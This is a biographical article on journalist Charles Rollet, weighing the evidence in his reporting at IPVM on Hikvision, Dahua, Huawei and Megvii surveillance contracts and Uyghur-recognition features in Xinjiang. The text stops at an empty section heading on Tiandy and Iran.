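# Charles Rollet: reporting on Chinese surveillance companies at IPVM and on AI companies at TechCrunch and Business Insider

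## His career and the publications he worked for

Charles Rollet is a journalist who reports on technology companies. He was a business reporter in Cambodia and then an intern at the Wall Street Journal, on a team that won a Gerald Loeb Award, a major American prize for business journalism, for a series on surveillance in China. He later worked for about six years at IPVM (Internet Protocol Video Market), an American subscription publication that tests and reports on surveillance equipment, where he investigated Chinese camera makers and their dealings with the Chinese state. He moved to the technology news site TechCrunch in December 2024 and to Business Insider in May 2025, and has covered artificial intelligence at both.

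### The Phnom Penh Post

Rollet graduated from Northwestern University in 2014 with a bachelor's degree in history and a minor in Slavic studies. He joined the Phnom Penh Post, an English-language newspaper in Cambodia, through Princeton in Asia, a programme that places recent graduates in jobs across the region. According to NYU Journalism's *BER student Charles Rollet has been named a 2017 Overseas Press Club* (2016), he spent a year there as a fellow and another eight months on the staff. The OPC Foundation (2017), a charity that gives scholarships to aspiring foreign correspondents, says he was there for two years. Neither source gives the months he started and left, but if he started soon after graduating, he left in the first half of 2016. By that December he was a graduate student at New York University.

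Most of the job was daily business news. Open Development Cambodia's *The Phnom Penh Post*, an online listing of the newspaper's reports, includes two articles under his name from about June 2015. In one, "Special tax on QIP rolled back", Rollet reported that the Ministry of Economy and Finance had dropped a special tax the week before. Japanese businesses had complained that the tax, which applied to goods they imported for re-export, undermined their status as Qualified Investment Projects, which Cambodia grants to approved investors along with tax breaks. The article must have run in the first half of June, because the General Department of Customs and Excise's *Specific Tax on imported production inputs and supporting industries* (2015), a notice to customs offices dated 4 June, refers to the finance minister's handwritten approval of 29 May.

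For the other article, Tilleke & Gibbins, a regional law firm based in Bangkok, told the paper that it would open in Cambodia within weeks and focus on intellectual property. The Cambodian bar association was then renewing its campaign against foreign lawyers who, in its view, practised there illegally.

He also covered fugitive Russian billionaires, and was nominated for a Society of Publishers in Asia award for his work on a rocket-gambling scheme at the Thai border. Vice's *A Look into the Dangerous World of Homemade Rocket Gambling* is probably his account of the same scheme, but the only evidence is its subject and a closing line inviting readers to follow "Charles" on Twitter. The writer describes soldiers at the site asking his driver whether he was a journalist. He also quotes Sophal Ear, who wrote a book on foreign aid to Cambodia, on officials there who sell licences for dubious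 activities to the highest bidder.

### New York University and the Wall Street Journal

Rollet finished a master's degree in business and economic reporting at New York University in 2018. While he was there, the OPC Foundation gave him its Jerry Flint Fellowship for International Business Reporting. His winning essay was about beer distribution in Cambodia, where Heineken's attempt to set up its own delivery chain caused a nationwide shortage of its beer and a permanent loss of market share.

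The foundation also arranged a fellowship at the Wall Street Journal, where Rollet interned in the summer of 2017. The foundation places him in the Hong Kong bureau, both in 2017 and in its later notice, *Charles Rollet Joins Business Insider*, but the Overseas Press Club's *People Column* places him in Beijing. NYU Journalism's *BER Alumnus Charles Rollet Named Finalist for Gerald Loeb Award* (2018) connects the internship with "China's Surveillance State", the series that won the Loeb Award in the international category on 25 June 2018. He graduated that month, according to NYU Journalism (2018).

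Thirteen people shared that prize. Rollet is eighth on the list of winners from UCLA Anderson (2018), the business school that runs the awards. Reporters listed before him include Josh Chin and Liza Lin, who went on to write at length about Chinese surveillance. The award shows that Rollet was reporting on the subject before he joined IPVM, but the list does not show how much of the series was his work.

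### IPVM

In December, Roush (2024) wrote in *TechCrunch hires Rollet as a senior writer* that Rollet had spent the previous six years at IPVM, covering business, AI and human rights. That puts his arrival in the second half of 2018, within months of his master's degree.

John Honovich had founded IPVM ten years earlier, in 2008, after unhappy experiences at security-technology firms that, in his view, promised more than they delivered. According to *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State*, a profile in The Atlantic (McLaughlin, 2022), he began by collecting industry news from elsewhere, then added commentary, and later ran crude camera tests in parking lots and from his balcony. By 2022 IPVM had about 25 employees and a 12,000-square-foot test hall in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, with lockers holding some 600 cameras that its technicians had tested and taken apart.

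Magazines about security cameras ordinarily sell advertising to the companies whose products they review. IPVM's founder, Honovich, believes that advertisers have in effect "bought" many of these magazines, so he started IPVM with his own money, refused to run advertisements and charged readers for subscriptions. The company also turns down sponsorship and consulting fees from manufacturers. It had more than 10,000 subscribers at the start of 2020 and more than 15,000 in 2022. For most of its history, its subscribers were people who worked in commercial surveillance and wanted to know whether products worked as advertised.

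During the coronavirus pandemic, many companies sold thermal cameras that were supposed to pick out people with a fever. McLaughlin watched Ethan Ace, the head of testing, try one from a Chinese manufacturer. Ace passed as healthy with his glasses on. When he took them off, an alarm sounded because the camera read his temperature as too high. This was one improvised trial, but IPVM employees had already published a study of such devices in the *Journal of Biomedical Optics* in March 2021. They found that the manufacturers' software could shift readings to make up for imprecise measurement, which made the cameras less useful for finding sick people.

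Other staff did desk research on company filings and financial documents. Rollet's reporting belongs to this side of IPVM, which already covered China before he joined. Honovich told McLaughlin that he had never decided to concentrate on the country. Chinese firms were entering the American market with cheap equipment that kept improving, and a publication about cameras had to cover them. Ace realised how big the Chinese industry was only in 2015, when he went to a large security trade show in China. That year IPVM criticised Hikvision, the largest of the Chinese makers, for obscuring its ties to the Chinese government. The Chinese authorities blocked IPVM's website in October 2018, around the time Rollet started.

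For that reason, IPVM's reputation is a poor measure of Rollet's. McLaughlin's profile names four people who worked at IPVM (Honovich, Ace, head of operations Don Maye and researcher Conor Healy), but not Rollet. Authorship is even harder to trace when IPVM found a document and a newspaper such as the Washington Post or the Los Angeles Times based a story on it.

Rollet also freelanced for Wired and Gizmodo, according to Roush, and Foreign Policy and the news site Coda Story published his investigations into Chinese surveillance. The Coda Story articles date from 2019, when he was already on staff at IPVM, so some of his findings reached general readers without going through the trade publication.

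### Hikvision, Dahua and Xinjiang

Hikvision and Dahua come up often in this work. Hikvision, founded in 2001 in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou, is the world's largest maker of video surveillance equipment and had more than 42,000 employees in 2021. Dahua, from the same city, is the second-largest Chinese maker. Both sell to shops, offices and households around the world, and to police forces. Other companies resell some of their cameras under different brand names, so buyers may not know who made them.

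Hikvision's ownership has been disputed for years. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned electronics conglomerate, owns about 39 per cent of the company, far more than any other shareholder. Hikvision's chairman has also been chairman of the subsidiary. McLaughlin calls Hikvision majority-owned by a Chinese state company, but the subsidiary's stake is less than half.

Xinjiang, in north-west China, is the home of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. From 2017 the authorities there detained Uyghurs, Kazakhs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities on a mass scale, in camps that the Chinese government described as vocational training centres. Outside estimates reach a million detainees or more. Outside the camps, police put up checkpoints and cameras, searched phones, and fed the data into a system called the Integrated Joint Operations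 Platform (IJOP), which flags people for investigation or detention. In August 2022 the United Nations human rights office reported a "consistent pattern of invasive electronic surveillance" in the region and concluded that China's actions there might amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects these accusations.

The Xinjiang authorities bought much of this equipment from commercial suppliers, including Hikvision and Dahua, and public purchasing leaves records that a reporter can find from abroad. Those records became more important as China restricted the work of foreign correspondents. Dahlia Peterson, a researcher at Georgetown University, told McLaughlin in 2022 that the information was still out there, but that getting it had become a game of cat and mouse as China put up technical barriers to outsiders.

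The United States government responded to the camera makers' role in several ways. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision and Dahua on its Entity List because of the treatment of Uyghurs and other minorities, along with six other Chinese technology companies and police bodies in Xinjiang. Anyone sending American goods, software or technology to a listed organisation generally needs a licence, which the department can refuse. For a camera maker, the restriction mainly affects components, such as the chips that run image-recognition software. Hikvision objected that the decision had no basis in fact.

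The Entity List does not stop Americans from buying Hikvision cameras, and shops could lawfully keep selling a camera years after its manufacturer was listed. Separate rules cover purchases. From August 2019, federal agencies could no longer buy equipment from the two companies, for national security reasons, and in November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving their new products for the American market.

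### TechCrunch and Business Insider

Roush reported on 3 December 2024 that TechCrunch had hired Rollet as a senior writer on artificial intelligence, security and startups. Rollet stayed for less than half a year. On 15 May 2025, Roush (2025) reported in *Business Insider hires TechCrunch's Rollet* that Business Insider had hired him as a technology reporter. The OPC Foundation lists him as a tech correspondent there, covering the largest technology companies and AI.

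At IPVM, Rollet wrote for subscribers who buy, sell or install security equipment. TechCrunch and Business Insider have a broader readership interested in technology and business. His subject has also changed, and the companies he now covers are mostly American.

The most recent evidence of where he works is *Charles Rollet*, a speaker profile from the AI industry conference HumanX. He spoke there in April 2026, in a session on how venture capital investors shape public discussion of AI. HumanX updated the profile after that event to advertise the next one in March 2027, and it still lists him as a tech correspondent at Business Insider. It credits him with major stories on security at the data-labelling company Scale AI, the sources of Anthropic's training data and Meta's effort to build superintelligence. Conferences use such profiles to promote their speakers, so "major" is best read as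 advertising, but the list is a fair indication of the companies he has covered since he left the surveillance trade press.

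## Investigations built on tenders, company statements and academic papers

Rollet built his early reporting on Xinjiang largely from documents anyone could find online. The most useful were tenders, in which a government lists what it wants to buy and on what terms. A tender for a surveillance system can include the number of cameras, the buildings they are for and how many years the winning company must operate them. He also used what companies told investors and customers about themselves and, in 2019, journal papers by computer scientists.

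### The Foreign Policy article

Foreign Policy published Rollet's article "In China's Far West, Companies Cash in on Surveillance Program That Targets Muslims" on 13 June 2018, the month he graduated from New York University. He argued that the crackdown had given Chinese surveillance companies, often backed by Western investors and suppliers, a lucrative market and a place to test new equipment. The article's opening (also online as the Human Rights Foundation's *In China's Far West, Companies Cash in on Surveillance Program*, 2018) describes compulsory face scans at petrol stations and "Wi-Fi sniffers", devices that secretly collect data from nearby phones and computers. Hikvision and Dahua, he wrote, together supplied about a third of the world market for security cameras and related goods and had a combined market value of $70 billion.

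Rollet drew much of his evidence from other people's work. He credited analysts and activists with the point about Western money. On Hikvision's parent, China Electronics Technology Group, he cited a Bloomberg report that the group was developing a facial-recognition system to alert the authorities when certain people left designated areas, and an Associated Press count of 27 bids by the group for government contracts in Xinjiang.

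Earlier, on 23 April, IPVM published his report that the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua had won more than $1 billion in government-backed projects in the region, according to *Surveillance Tech Series* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a pair of briefings for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group in Washington. So he was writing for IPVM at least a month before he finished his degree, whether or not he had joined the staff.

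### Dahua's five projects

IPVM published *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* on 28 November 2018, and Setiwaldi credits it to Rollet. It covers five large projects, worth nearly $1 billion in total, that Dahua had won from local governments in Xinjiang.

By far the largest was in Yarkant County, where Dahua had a $686 million contract that it had disclosed to the Shenzhen Stock Exchange in July 2017. Under the build-operate-transfer contract, Dahua would spend one year building the system and nine years operating it, then hand it over to the authorities. Dahua's announcement listed a platform for sharing video across the county, "convenience police stations" and building work for "rural stability". The Xinjiang authorities were building thousands of these small police stations, and Uyghur and human rights groups told Reuters that the stations' real purpose was to spy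 on the population.

Rollet gave Yarkant's population as about 850,000, so the contract price comes to roughly $800 per resident, or about $80 a year over the life of the contract. In Moyu, another Xinjiang county, Hikvision had a $46 million contract for a population of about 530,000, or less than $90 per resident in total. The comparison is rough because the Yarkant price also covered police stations and other construction. Rollet suggested that the high spending might reflect Yarkant's history of unrest, including riots in 2014 in which at least 100 people died.

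Rollet had the tender itself for the Qiemo County project, a $61 million contract that Dahua won in 2017 together with a local firm, Leon Technology, again with one year of building and nine of operation. The tender called for police stations in towns and villages, data centres, checkpoints, and a system for capturing wireless MAC addresses from a movable terminal. Equipment that collects these addresses, which identify phones and laptops on wireless networks, can record which devices passed a spot and when. Police can compare those times with camera footage to connect a phone with a face. Rollet described the system in his own words as a "Wi-Fi sniffer", which seems fair.

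Human Rights Watch had reported that Wi-Fi sniffers in Xinjiang fed data into the IJOP, the police data system, but Rollet wrote that IPVM had found no evidence of Dahua directly supplying either the IJOP or the re-education camps.

The part on the city of Changji relies on a local government announcement and local press reports. In 2017 Dahua began building an industrial park there for research, manufacturing and logistics. Local media wrote that it would develop technology for "ensuring stability in Xinjiang" and for Central Asia. Dahua's founder, Fu Liquan, attended the ceremony that August. He had also spoken at Dahua's business conferences in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2015 and 2016, and at the 2016 conference he mentioned more than 150 sales and service employees in Xinjiang. Local officials and company founders tend to exaggerate the promise of such projects, so these statements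 are better evidence of Dahua's plans than of what the park later did.

Dahua disclosed in its report for the third quarter of 2018 that the Yarkant project had stopped temporarily when it was about half built, because of a national crackdown on government debt. Yarkant made up more than two-thirds of the headline figure of "nearly $1 billion". Rollet reported the halt, but the total at the top of the article still includes the full value of the contract.

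He also found no announcements of large new projects in Xinjiang by either company in 2018. He suggested that either local governments had run short of money, or they and the companies had stopped publicising the work because of criticism abroad. If the second explanation is right, the public record after 2017 understates what the companies were doing.

### Hikvision, the camps and the mosques

Rollet had published a similar report on Hikvision eight weeks earlier. The International Campaign for Tibet's *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet* names him as the author of "Evidence Of Hikvision's Involvement With Xinjiang IJOP And Re-Education Camps", which IPVM published on 2 October 2018. He found that Hikvision had won surveillance contracts covering at least two camps and was helping to build the IJOP.

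According to IPVM, the tender for Pishan County required cameras in mosques and in a "Transformation Through Education Center". Hikvision was to spend one year building the system and 20 years operating it. The Moyu tender included six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp.

The claim about the IJOP is harder to establish. Hikvision's parent company built the platform, but that does not show what Hikvision itself did. Conor Healy of IPVM reviewed the evidence again in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses* (2022) and wrote only that there was "some" evidence linking Hikvision directly to the construction. One piece is a contract reported by Human Rights Watch, for which Healy links to Rollet's Foreign Policy article. The other is a 2018 job advertisement by an Urumqi technology company, which wrote that it was cooperating with Hikvision and its parent on the "overall project"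 and mentioned the IJOP by name. The advertisement came from a third company and gave no detail of Hikvision's part in the work, so it is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

The mosque project is the best known of these findings, but Rollet was not the first to report it. Dooley (2018), in *Chinese firms cash in on Xinjiang's growing police state*, a report from Moyu for the news agency AFP on 27 June, described a tender for around 35,000 cameras to monitor the county's streets, schools, offices and 967 mosques. Dooley also reported AFP's finding, which did not come from the tender, that the authorities had sent a fifth of the adults in one Moyu village to the camps.

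Rollet's report, "Hikvision Wins PRC Government Forced Facial Recognition Project Across 967 Mosques", followed on 16 July. He added that the tender required 4,835 cameras, five for each mosque, and a video link through which officials could broadcast approved sermons. Setiwaldi describes them in one place as facial-recognition cameras and in another as a mixture of facial-recognition and ordinary cameras. A mixture is more likely, because Biometric Update's *Hikvision providing nearly one thousand facial recognition cameras for surveillance system*, which followed a Financial Times story on IPVM's finding, puts the facial-recognition cameras at the mosque entrances. That suggests each mosque would have one facial-recognition camera and four ordinary ones.

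Moyu and Pishan were two of five projects Hikvision won in 2017. The table uses the figures Healy compiled from contract documents and company filings.

| Project | Value | Hikvision to operate until | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pishan County | $53 million | 2040 | Facial recognition across the county; mosques; a camp |
| Moyu County | $46 million | 2035 | About 35,000 cameras; 967 mosques; a camp |
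| Yutian County | $58 million | 2034 | "Safe city" policing system; mosques |
| Urumqi high-tech zone | $73 million | 2028 | About 30,000 cameras; checkpoints; drones |
| Lop County | $55 million | No date given | County-wide surveillance; video monitoring centre |

### From a contract to a working camera

A tender is good evidence of what officials wanted, because they wrote it to buy those things. The Moyu tender shows that they wanted cameras at every mosque in the county, and the award shows that Hikvision agreed to supply them for a known price. Neither document shows that anyone installed all 4,835 cameras, or that the police used one of them to detain a particular person.

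The prices also need careful reading. New Lines Institute's *The Global Implications of Re-education Technologies in Northwest China* says Dahua received over $900 million in 2017. That was roughly the value of its contracts, and it had been paid far less. Dooley explained that under these public-private partnerships, the company put up much of the money and the local government paid it back with a guaranteed return. Moyu County offered Hikvision eight per cent a year and hoped to raise the money from traffic fines, which the new cameras would help it collect.

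For some of the projects, later evidence supports part of what the tenders showed. In 2019 Hikvision hired the lawyer Pierre-Richard Prosper, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, to review its five contracts. The Intercept's *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official* (2023) quotes him telling a conference in Sydney that Hikvision had bid for about 15 projects in Xinjiang, won five and begun work. He called Moyu "the most concerning on paper", because the contract mentioned Uyghurs and religious facilities. His account confirms that the contract contained the language Dooley and Rollet had found in the tender.

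Prosper's firm nevertheless concluded that Hikvision had not knowingly or intentionally committed human rights abuses. IPVM replied that Hikvision must have known what the systems were for, since it had agreed to build and run them itself for 11 to 21 years. The contracts are strong evidence that it knew. Because its contract lists the mosques, Hikvision can much less plausibly say it didn't know where its cameras would end up than a manufacturer that sells through dealers could. The contract cannot show what Hikvision's managers intended.

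In December 2024 Dahua told the Shenzhen exchange that it was leaving five Xinjiang projects dating from 2016 and 2017, probably the ones in Rollet's report. Some had already ended early and others were still running, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. So at least some of the projects got past the planning stage. Hikvision had disclosed a similar exit earlier that month, according to Turkistan Times' *China's Dahua Technology Ends Xinjiang Projects*.

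Tenders are issued before the equipment is used, so they can't show that police used it on particular people. That evidence came from leaked police files, which Axios drew on for *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022). In those files, the IJOP processed number plates that Hikvision cameras had recorded.

Tenders can also leave the supplier unclear. In late 2019 IPVM listed 12 government projects across China that required software that could pick out Uyghurs. The buyers ranged from provincial police to a court in the southern region of Guangxi. IPVM acknowledged that the documents did not show who was providing the software. It had also found a draft national guideline that specified only 70 per cent accuracy, but had not found the final version, a problem it called common with Chinese records.

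Even when the supplier is known, it may dispute what it delivered. In 2023 IPVM asked Hikvision about a project the company had won at Minjiang University, in Fujian province, that included "fasting month" alerts for ethnic minority students. Hikvision responded the next day in *IMPORTANT* (2023), a letter to its business partners, that it does not offer ethnic minority recognition. Without access to the installed system, an outsider cannot tell from the requirement and the denial what Hikvision delivered.

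The number of projects is also uncertain, and the five contracts are best treated as a minimum. Healy suspected that Hikvision's work in Xinjiang went far beyond them, but could not prove it because tender documents for most surveillance projects there are unavailable.

### Infinova and the disappearing web pages

Public records also have a practical weakness because their owners can take them down. The Dahua report marks several of its links as no longer available, including those to the Qiemo tender and the Changji announcement.

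In March 2019 Rollet posted on Twitter about Infinova, a surveillance manufacturer based in the United States. China Digital Times reproduced the posts in *U.S. Companies Fuel Surveillance in China* (2019). He wrote that Infinova had sold video management software for "smart cities" in Xinjiang in 2017 and had boasted of being one of the regional police authorities' top recommended brands. After IPVM asked about this, according to Rollet, Infinova deleted every mention of Xinjiang from its website and persuaded a trade magazine to delete an old interview in which one of its managers claimed that the company had more than 130,000 cameras in the region.

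That number comes from a manager promoting his company, so it may be too high. The deletions suggest that Infinova had come to see its business in Xinjiang as embarrassing, but they don't confirm the number.

In the same posts, Rollet wrote that Hikvision and Dahua relied substantially on the American suppliers Intel, Nvidia, Seagate and Western Digital for their AI, storage and smart-city products. At a trade-show booth where Seagate was promoting its work with the two companies, he asked a representative whether Seagate was reconsidering its relationship with Hikvision because of Xinjiang. The representative told him, "We support everyone as long as they purchase our products." The remark suggests that nobody had briefed the staff on the subject, but it does not establish Seagate's policy.

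### Face recognition in Western journals

Rollet used the same approach to investigate universities in his two articles for Coda Story, "Western Academia Helps Build China's Automated Racism" (6 August 2019) and "Influential US scientist under fire for Xinjiang links" (12 September 2019). His public sources were journal papers, conference programmes and company websites.

The August article opens with "Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition", a study that a data-mining journal owned by the American publisher Wiley published in 2018. Four professors in China and one in Australia used more than 7,000 photographs of 300 Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean students at Dalian Minzu University, in north-eastern China. They found that software could predict ethnicity effectively by concentrating on T-shaped regions of the face. Os Keyes, a doctoral student, had already drawn attention to the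 paper in May, in a Twitter post that spread widely.

Rollet read the paper closely and asked questions about it. The authors wrote that face recognition had great potential in border control, customs checks and public security, and the paper did not mention the students' consent. James Leibold, who studies ethnicity in China at La Trobe University in Australia, told him that the students might not have understood how the researchers would use their data. Rollet also wrote that there was no evidence that Xinjiang's police or Chinese surveillance companies had directly applied the results. Like a tender, the paper is evidence of what its authors were trying to do and the uses they had in mind, but not of whether the results were used.

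The journal's editor-in-chief, Witold Pedrycz, had already defended the paper in a statement, saying that it had gone through a "stringent editorial process" and that the editors and Wiley did not support malicious uses of it. Neither he nor Wiley answered Rollet's questions. Curtin University, which employed the Australian co-author, did not answer either, although it had announced a review of its research approval procedures the month before, after other journalists reported on his work.

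Rollet then turned to the Chinese Conference on Biometric Recognition, the country's largest academic meeting on the subject, which Xinjiang University hosted in Urumqi in August 2018. By then the mass detentions were international news. Three prominent researchers from the United States gave keynote speeches: Anil Jain of Michigan State University, Qiang Ji of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Gang Hua, then at Microsoft. Springer Nature, the academic publisher, sponsored the conference and published its papers. Rollet acknowledged that none of those papers dealt with recognising Uyghur faces, but a paper at the 2016 conference had. At the 2018 conference, researchers from Xinjiang Police College and Xinjiang University presented a way to find text about "extreme religion and terrorism" hidden in images.

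None of the three speakers replied. Michigan State declined to take part, and Rensselaer said that its faculty regularly present at international conferences. Microsoft denied having any surveillance projects with the Chinese government but did not answer about Hua. Springer Nature defended the conference as a well-regarded forum for open discussion.

The September article focuses on Jain, one of the most influential researchers in biometrics. Conference web pages and a news photograph showed that he had sat on the conference's advisory board and received an honorary certificate. On the same trip he visited a former colleague in Sichuan whose surveillance company, Wisesoft, uses Jain's research in its 3D face recognition. Rollet quoted two academics who criticised Jain for going, and the Uyghur Human Rights Project called on universities to review their staff's research in China. Rollet wrote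 that it was difficult to confirm how much Jain knew about the situation in Xinjiang. The article makes a weaker case than the reports on Hikvision and Dahua, both because of this uncertainty and because attending a conference is much further from police work than running cameras in a mosque.

The clearest result was that, by 9 August, three days after the first article appeared, the organisers of a facial recognition competition at Imperial College London had dropped DeepGlint, a Chinese AI start-up, as a sponsor. On its Chinese website, DeepGlint had advertised Uyghur recognition to police and boasted of several security projects in Xinjiang. The competition's organiser told Rollet that he had not known about this and would not accept the company's money in future.

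## Investigations built on obtained documents, and what followed from them

Besides the tenders that governments publish, Rollet and his colleagues at IPVM worked from documents that outsiders were not supposed to see, or that companies had left online without expecting a journalist to read them. These included a signed contract, police user guides and a recording of a private speech. They come closer than a tender to showing what the equipment could do. IPVM published some of these findings under a collective byline, so Rollet's own part is often unclear.

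### The Chengmai contract

In July 2023 IPVM reported on an 85-page, $6 million contract that the authorities in Chengmai County had awarded the previous December. Chengmai is on the island of Hainan, at the opposite end of China from Xinjiang. The contract specified a range of Hikvision equipment, including a product with Uyghur detection in its "standard configuration". In an email for The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*, Rollet wrote that the contract "raises concerns about whether Hikvision has ever actually phased out" such technology. He spoke for the report, but IPVM's summary of it does not name an author.

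The China Project later corrected its article because the county had not awarded the contract directly to Hikvision. A Register story, which Turkistan Times reposted as *GPU giant says you can't stop secondary sales* (2023), reported that the Chinese government had paid Hikvision $6 million, a stronger claim than the corrected article made. Presumably another company won the contract and bought the equipment from Hikvision or a dealer, so it is unknown how much Hikvision received.

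The system also used Nvidia hardware, although American companies had needed a licence to supply Hikvision since October 2019. Nvidia told IPVM that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products".

The contract matters mainly because Hikvision had said three years earlier that its current products no longer had minority recognition. In 2020 it told the Danish newspaper Politiken that it had "removed the function through a firmware update", and referred the paper to a New York Times article of April 2019. In that article, an unnamed person said that Hikvision had begun phasing out the function in 2018. The often-repeated date of 2018 therefore came from an anonymous source, whose account Hikvision later endorsed.

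*Hikvision says it began phasing out an automatic minority recognition feature* (2020), an aggregator's summary of IPVM's report on this reply, credits the report to Rollet. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* explains that Hikvision had advertised two functions, one that classified faces as "ethnic minority" or not and one that identified Uyghurs specifically. Hikvision told Politiken that the function it removed "was not focused on any single ethnic group", which fits the first function better. The company may have kept the second, and it declined to clarify.

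IPVM's earlier reporting had already given reason to doubt the 2018 date. In November 2019 it had found a page on Hikvision's Chinese website for a camera that the company said could tell Uyghurs from Han, China's majority population, with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The page had been online since April of that year, and Hikvision deleted it soon after IPVM asked about it. IPVM's article spread widely on Twitter, where a reporter for The Verge mistook an IPVM illustration for Hikvision marketing. IPVM removed the picture and wrote to the people sharing it. It also replaced illustrations that had shown a man from the Hui, a different Muslim minority.

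Rollet returned to the subject in October 2023. *China* (Rollet and Kashga, 2023), an entry on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, reports that a guide for programmers using Hikvision's latest platform listed "are they an ethnic minority" among the things the software could analyse. Hikvision deleted that too when IPVM asked for comment.

Hikvision probably did not fully remove the functions in 2018, since they still appeared in the Chengmai contract, which officials awarded in 2022, and in a programming guide that Hikvision itself had online in 2023. However, someone may have copied an old product specification into the contract, and neither a specification nor a line in a programming guide proves that a function works.

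### The recording of Hikvision's reviewer

Rollet's byline is clearest on a report about Prosper, the former ambassador who reviewed Hikvision's Xinjiang contracts. A list of reports accompanying IPVM's *Dahua Specifies Uyghur Man Whose Religion is Islam In Community Security API* names Rollet as the Prosper report's only author. Hikvision had kept the review secret for two years when IPVM obtained speeches from an event for the company's business partners.

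Axios and The Intercept covered Prosper's remarks in April 2023. In Axios' *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs* (2023), he describes receiving at least 15,000 pages of documents, of which his team read about 5,000 "line by line". The Intercept (2023) obtained a Hikvision contract for Moyu County, according to which Uyghurs made up about 97 per cent of the population and most of them believed in Islam.

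Prosper told Hikvision's partners that "the Western world would not accept the targeting of one group", according to The China Project. He called the matter a "blind spot" for a Chinese company with limited awareness of such conventions, and said he was "very, very comfortable" with his conclusion in the company's favour. The recording is valuable because Prosper was defending the company to a friendly audience and had no reason to exaggerate how explicit the contracts were.

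### Dahua's alerts and the 2021 patents

The Los Angeles Times made the report on Dahua public in February 2021. IPVM gave the newspaper screenshots of user guides for Dahua's police software, which referred several times to a "real-time warning for Uighurs" and also mentioned a warning for "non-local Uighurs". A guide to another police tool listed "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations" among the people the tool could track. The newspaper's article, *Major camera company can sort people by race* (2021), credits IPVM as an organisation and does not indicate what Rollet contributed.

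The newspaper could not establish whether any police force had used the warnings. According to the guides, the function needed particular equipment, so many Dahua cameras may not have supported it. But there was also evidence from outside IPVM. In November 2020 the engineer Serge Bazanski had found an attribute for Uyghurs in code that Dahua had posted on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. Dahua took the code down and told the South China Morning Post that it did not sell products with an "ethnicity-focused recognition function". Three months later the guides, written for police customers, made that denial hard to believe.

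Daniel Lewkovitz, a Dahua customer who runs an Australian security company, had noticed that Dahua's desktop software could filter people by race while he was going through footage to help the police. He told the newspaper that his firm would stop working with Dahua. A group of US senators wrote to Amazon to ask why it had bought Dahua equipment, reportedly 1,500 thermal cameras for $10 million.

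Dahua reacted differently to a later IPVM finding about its documentation. According to Biometric Update, the company accepted that the wording was authentic and thanked IPVM for pointing out "this error", but still denied that its products were central to the repression.

Rollet's role is clearer in the report on patents, which IPVM published on 12 January 2021. He was the IPVM researcher Asher-Schapiro quoted on the software's purpose in *Chinese tech patents tools that can detect, track Uighurs*. Rollet said police could run the software on a large database of faces and it would flag the ones it had marked as Uyghur. He also argued that any Chinese company selling facial recognition to the police was "going to have this kind of Uighur-detecting analytics", a prediction about a whole industry that a handful of patents cannot prove.

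Huawei had filed one application jointly with the Chinese Academy of Sciences in July 2018, for ways to identify pedestrians by attributes that included race, with Han and Uyghur as examples. Huawei said the reference to race "should never have become part of the application" and asked the Chinese patent office for permission to remove it, according to Biometric Update's *Huawei, Megvii, SenseTime patents describing biometric ethnicity detection, tracking revealed*. The facial recognition company Megvii called the wording of its own patent "open to misunderstanding" and denied that it had developed or would sell ethnic labelling. It told the BBC that it would withdraw the patent, The Next Web (2021) reported. IPVM also found a SenseTime application that covered recognising Uyghurs, and one from the online retailer Alibaba that mentioned race but not Uyghurs.

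Companies patent many things they never build, so a patent application is weaker evidence of a working product than a user guide is. But it shows that someone at the company thought identifying Uyghurs was a use worth writing down.

### The "Uyghur alarm" and the Washington Post

IPVM has often worked with larger news organisations. Reuters based a 2021 report on documents IPVM obtained; it covered a surveillance system that Henan province had commissioned, partly to track journalists and international students. The New York Times used IPVM's records in a June 2022 investigation of Chinese policing. IPVM's December 2020 collaboration with the Washington Post had the most visible results.

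The investigation began with a test report that Huawei had marked confidential but put on its own European website, where anyone could find it through Google. The report was dated 8 January 2018. Huawei had tested whether Megvii's facial recognition software would run on its video system, for which Huawei supplied the servers, storage, network equipment and cameras. The testers recorded whether the software passed on each of dozens of "basic functions". It passed on one called a "Uyghur alert", and it also passed a test of whether it could determine ethnicity as one of several facial attributes.

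IPVM shared the document exclusively with the Post, according to Identity Review's *Potential Huawei and Megvii Biometric Technology Fuels Uighur Detection*, and both published on 8 December. Huawei told IPVM that the report was "simply a test" and that nobody had used the system in the real world. IPVM asked how Huawei could be certain of that. Megvii said it did not design its products to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. Huawei deleted the report from its website.

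Within a week the story had spread beyond the surveillance industry. Antoine Griezmann, a French footballer then at Barcelona, told his 30 million Instagram followers that he was ending his sponsorship deal with Huawei. Tommy Zwicky, vice-president of communications at Huawei Denmark, told a Danish journalist that he had resigned because he could not explain the alarm. The Chinese foreign ministry called the report "purely slander" in a fax to CNBC. Huawei changed its tone on 15 December, saying it took the allegations "very seriously" and was investigating them.

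IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) is the fullest account of the affair. Rollet posted updates below the article, first on Zwicky's resignation and then on how seven politicians in the United States, Canada, Britain and the European Parliament had reacted. In October 2021 he added that the State Department had cited the December media reports in its annual human rights report. The updates show that he followed the story for almost a year, but they do not establish that he found the document, and the Post quoted Honovich.

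The test report is good evidence that Megvii's software had the function and that Huawei checked it. Huawei's claim that nobody used the system is harder to assess, since the report lists no place where the software was installed.

### Tiandy and Iran

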